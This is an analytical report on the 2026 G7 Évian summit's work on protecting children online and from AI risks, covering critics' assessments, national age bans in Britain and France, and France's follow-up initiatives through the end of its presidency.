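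Many campaigners focused on AI. Ninety-five young people from 19 countries wrote a manifesto for the summit, saying that safeguards "cannot be left solely to the companies developing these tools", according to Citizen Digital's *Campaigners urge G7 chiefs to protect children from AI risks*. They worked through iRAISE, a coalition set up by the Paris Peace Forum, a French organisation that holds a yearly conference on international cooperation. The manifesto was not entirely independent of the French government, because its launch on 15 June carried the official label of France's G7 presidency, as the Paris Peace Forum's *Protecting Children in the Age of AI* (2026) announced.

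Large technology companies preferred to teach young people how to use AI rather than restrict their access, according to VietnamPlus' *G7 trước lời kêu gọi tăng cường bảo vệ trẻ em*. Sarah El Haïry, the French high commissioner for children, replied in effect that governments could not meet such a technology with makeshift measures.

In July, more than 100 organisations and experts, including Save the Children and Amnesty International, asked governments to move "from commitments to action", according to 5Rights Foundation's *100 organisations call for mandatory safety testing of AI used by children*. They addressed their ten proposed measures to a United Nations meeting on AI and were not judging the G7 in particular, but neither G7 text contains a duty like the mandatory testing they called for.

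The G7 Research Group at the University of Toronto was more generous. In *2026 Evian Summit Goals Set and Met* (van Nieuwstadt and Goheen, 2026), it gave the summit an A+ for its goal on minors. The average for the whole digital economy was B−, partly because the goal of reliable and efficient energy for AI, the subject French officials had found hardest in Paris, got an F. The group found nothing in the summit's texts that matched that goal.

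The A+ is less impressive than it looks because it measures whether the leaders addressed child safety in writing, not whether any child is safer. Before the summit, the analysts set goals in language as close as possible to that of G7 documents, then looked for matching sentences in what the leaders published. Their goal on minors included the phrase "physical, mental, and cognitive well-being and development", which comes from the ministers' declaration. The leaders borrowed so much from their ministers that they were very unlikely to score badly.

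In *Gen Z and Gen AI*, another assessment from the same group, Warren (2026) was more critical. She noted that the ministers had asked companies not to maximise minors' attention, although those companies aim to capture and hold attention. Such a request depends on companies acting against their commercial interest. Warren also observed that some G7 members had begun to turn to bans because voluntary safeguards worked badly. The day after she wrote this, the leaders issued their call without the sentence on attention.

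In *Can the G7 join together to protect young people online?* (2026), Eve Harrison-Taylor, a politics student at the University of Sheffield, judged the summit a failure on child safety. She objected that the leaders had created no oversight mechanism and no means of putting pressure on states or companies. She blamed the Trump administration's scepticism about international regulation, which she thought made the other leaders reluctant to press the matter. Her explanation fits the Canadian briefing, though she offers no evidence from the talks themselves. She was right about enforcement but slightly wrong about oversight, because the leaders did ask the ministers to assess progress, though the ministers would be assessing their own work.

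Le Hénanff had already answered this sort of criticism at the end of the Paris meeting, when she said the Principles would be a basis for stricter requirements on social media companies, according to Adnkronos' *G7 Adopts Common Principles to Protect Minors over Internet Use* (2026). On this view, a common text can be useful without binding anyone. A minister who proposes strict age checks can point out that all seven governments, including the American one, have called effective age assurance "key". That would make it harder for companies to present the checks as peculiar to one country, and for the US government to object to age assurance in principle.

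The argument is reasonable but hard to test. Warren made the related point that critics who fault the G7 for lacking binding rules are asking for something it doesn't do. On the other hand, the British consultation and the French bill were under way before the ministers adopted the Principles, so neither can have resulted from them. The text may be more useful in countries that have not yet drafted a law. Campaigners in Brazil, India and the other partner countries can quote a text their governments have endorsed.

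### The British ban

The British government announced a ban on social media for under-16s on 15 June, the day the Évian summit began, according to Harrison-Taylor. It also planned restrictions for older teenagers up to 18, including limits on access time. The government chose some of the strictest options in its consultation, and its age limit was a year higher than the one in the French bill.

The decision came seventeen days after the Paris meeting. It suggests that Britain wanted cautious wording in May because it had not yet responded to its consultation, rather than because it opposed strong protection for children in principle.

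The ban also suggests that any British objection to ruling out self-declaration was short-lived, because no government can enforce an age limit of 16 by asking children to type in their birth dates. By mid-June, Britain had committed to a policy that needs much the same checks on social networks as France had wanted.

Britain's ban does not disprove the French official's accusation, made to Politico, that Britain wanted to "water down" the G7 commitments. A country can want both a loose international text and a strict national law. It might, for example, want to design its ban without another government citing the G7 text against it. The ban is good evidence of Britain's policy on children but weaker evidence of its conduct in the talks.

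After announcing the ban, the British government still had to define which services count as social media and how they should check ages. Those details will determine how much stricter the British rules are than the French ones.

### Canada, France and the United States

Accounts differ on how close Canada was to a similar ban. Harrison-Taylor wrote that it was considering one, which is the safer description, while VietnamPlus listed it with Britain, Australia and Indonesia among countries that had introduced limits for under-16s or were doing so. Either way, at least three of the seven governments were pursuing or considering an age limit in June, but the leaders did not mention one in their call.

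The French bill moved more slowly than its supporters had hoped. According to *G7 France: The Évian Summit*, a publication produced for the summit, deputies had passed a version in late January and the Senate still had to vote. TVN24's *Jednoznaczny apel G7. Ochrona dzieci i młodzieży ma być priorytetem* noted that parliament was still considering the ban for under-15s on the last day of the summit. The prime minister convened the joint committee on 9 July, less than two months before the planned start in September.

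It is unclear whether the law took effect on time. Journal du Net's *Emmanuel Macron appelle à interdire l'IA présentant un risque pour les enfants* (November 2026) reports that Macron was still "battling" for a ban on certain social networks for under-15s. This suggests that France did not yet have everything he wanted, but it may refer to his campaign for an EU-wide rule. The word "certain" could also mean that the ban had become narrower than the one he called for in April.

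In the United States, the House of Representatives passed the KIDS Act on 29 June, twelve days after Trump joined the leaders' call. The bill's chatbot provisions have similar aims to the leaders' paragraph on conversational AI. But House Republicans had drafted the bill months earlier, and it still needed the Senate's approval. The vote is therefore evidence of what Congress could accept on child safety in 2026, but not of G7 influence.

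### What France did with the rest of its presidency

Before the Paris meeting, the French digital ministry's spokesperson had suggested that France could go further by December if it did not achieve enough in May. France kept working on child safety, but mostly outside the G7 or through research, where it needed less cooperation from reluctant members.

The first follow-up came on 26 June, when the privacy authorities of all seven countries signed a joint declaration on minors' data, according to MLex's *G7 data watchdogs consider minors' privacy risks with age verification, smart devices* (2026). It covered smart televisions, voice assistants and the privacy problems of age verification. Age verification bears directly on the Paris dispute because a stricter age check usually requires more personal data. But privacy authorities do not set their governments' social media policy, so their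 agreement is a poor guide to what the ministers would have accepted.

On 10 July, France, together with Spain and Kenya, launched a coalition of 18 states and several UN agencies on children's rights and AI. The French foreign ministry's *Launch of the Coalition for Children's Rights and Protection* (2026) presented it as building on the G7 presidency. Macron had taken a similar approach in February, when he asked India to join a "coalition of the willing". A voluntary coalition can adopt firmer language than the G7 because countries that object can stay out, but the coalition loses the weight that American support would bring.

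The digital ministers next met on 20 October, online, according to Jiji Press' *G7 Ministers Vow Closer Cooperation on AI Safety*. The agenda covered AI security and the protection of minors. France issued a chair's statement on AI security but not on the protection of minors, 春夏冬 (2026) reports in *G7デジタル相会合、フロンティアAIの安全で議長声明 専門ハイレベルグループ設置も選択肢*. The five partner countries that had supported the leaders' call joined the discussion on minors. The leaders had asked the ministers to meet regularly and to assess progress by the end of the year, so this meeting was an obvious occasion to publish an assessment. The ministers have until 31 December to do so under the French chair.

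France used the meeting to revive the scientific platform it had considered in February. Le Hénanff proposed an international platform on the risks that digital technology and screen use pose to minors. France wants to develop it with the World Health Organization and its network of research centres, according to Teleborsa's *G7, proposta una piattaforma internazionale per tutelare i minori dai rischi digitali* (2026).

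The platform would collect existing evidence in an international database, identify gaps and map current research so that scientists can work together. It would also develop common resources to make studies easier to compare. Governments cannot easily tell whether two studies conflict if one counts hours of screen time and the other counts only hours on social media. Better evidence could strengthen the case for rules on addictive features, but it could also give opponents a reason to wait for more research.

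The only doubts on record came from the Italian minister, Adolfo Urso, who shared the aims but wanted to know more about the platform's funding, governance and prospects, Teleborsa reported. Hisayuki Fujii, the Japanese minister, talked mainly about improving digital literacy and protecting children's rights, according to 春夏冬. Neither account includes an American or British reaction. France had kept its May promise to start discussions, but five months later the project was still roughly at that stage, with the ministers due to continue discussing how to launch the platform.

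France made more progress with companies. On 10 November, at the Paris Peace Forum, it secured a charter on AI and children that OpenAI, Anthropic and others supported. The signatories commit to a high level of safety and privacy by default and to adapting their products to children's stages of development, according to Boursorama's *IA générative* (2026). The charter also includes a research programme on the risks and possibilities of AI for young users. Macron said the companies would accept the principle of an audit and certification before making their models available to children, Journal du Net reported.

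France had wanted the Principles to produce company commitments of this sort. But the charter is not binding either, and it covers AI products, not the feeds and recommendation systems of social networks. Macron evidently did not think it was enough. He told the newspaper *Les Echos* that France would support European regulation and push the Americans and Canadians to do the same.

### The American presidency in 2027

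The United States takes over the G7 presidency in January 2027. In their declaration, the ministers say only that they welcome the American presidency and look forward to continued cooperation. They do not ask the United States to take up the Principles, and the leaders' deadline for assessing progress is the last day of the French presidency. The United States could therefore drop the subject of child safety as host without breaking any promise in either text.

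The administration could also keep the parts that fit its published policy, namely parental controls, chatbots and action against sexual abuse material. A meeting on those subjects would be easy to reconcile with the Principles, but it would probably give less attention to French concerns about addictive design and age checks.

The scientific platform has the least certain future. The United States left the WHO in January 2026, so it is unlikely to use its G7 presidency to build a project around that organisation. France could develop the platform with the WHO and any interested countries outside the G7, but it would first have to answer Urso's question about who pays.
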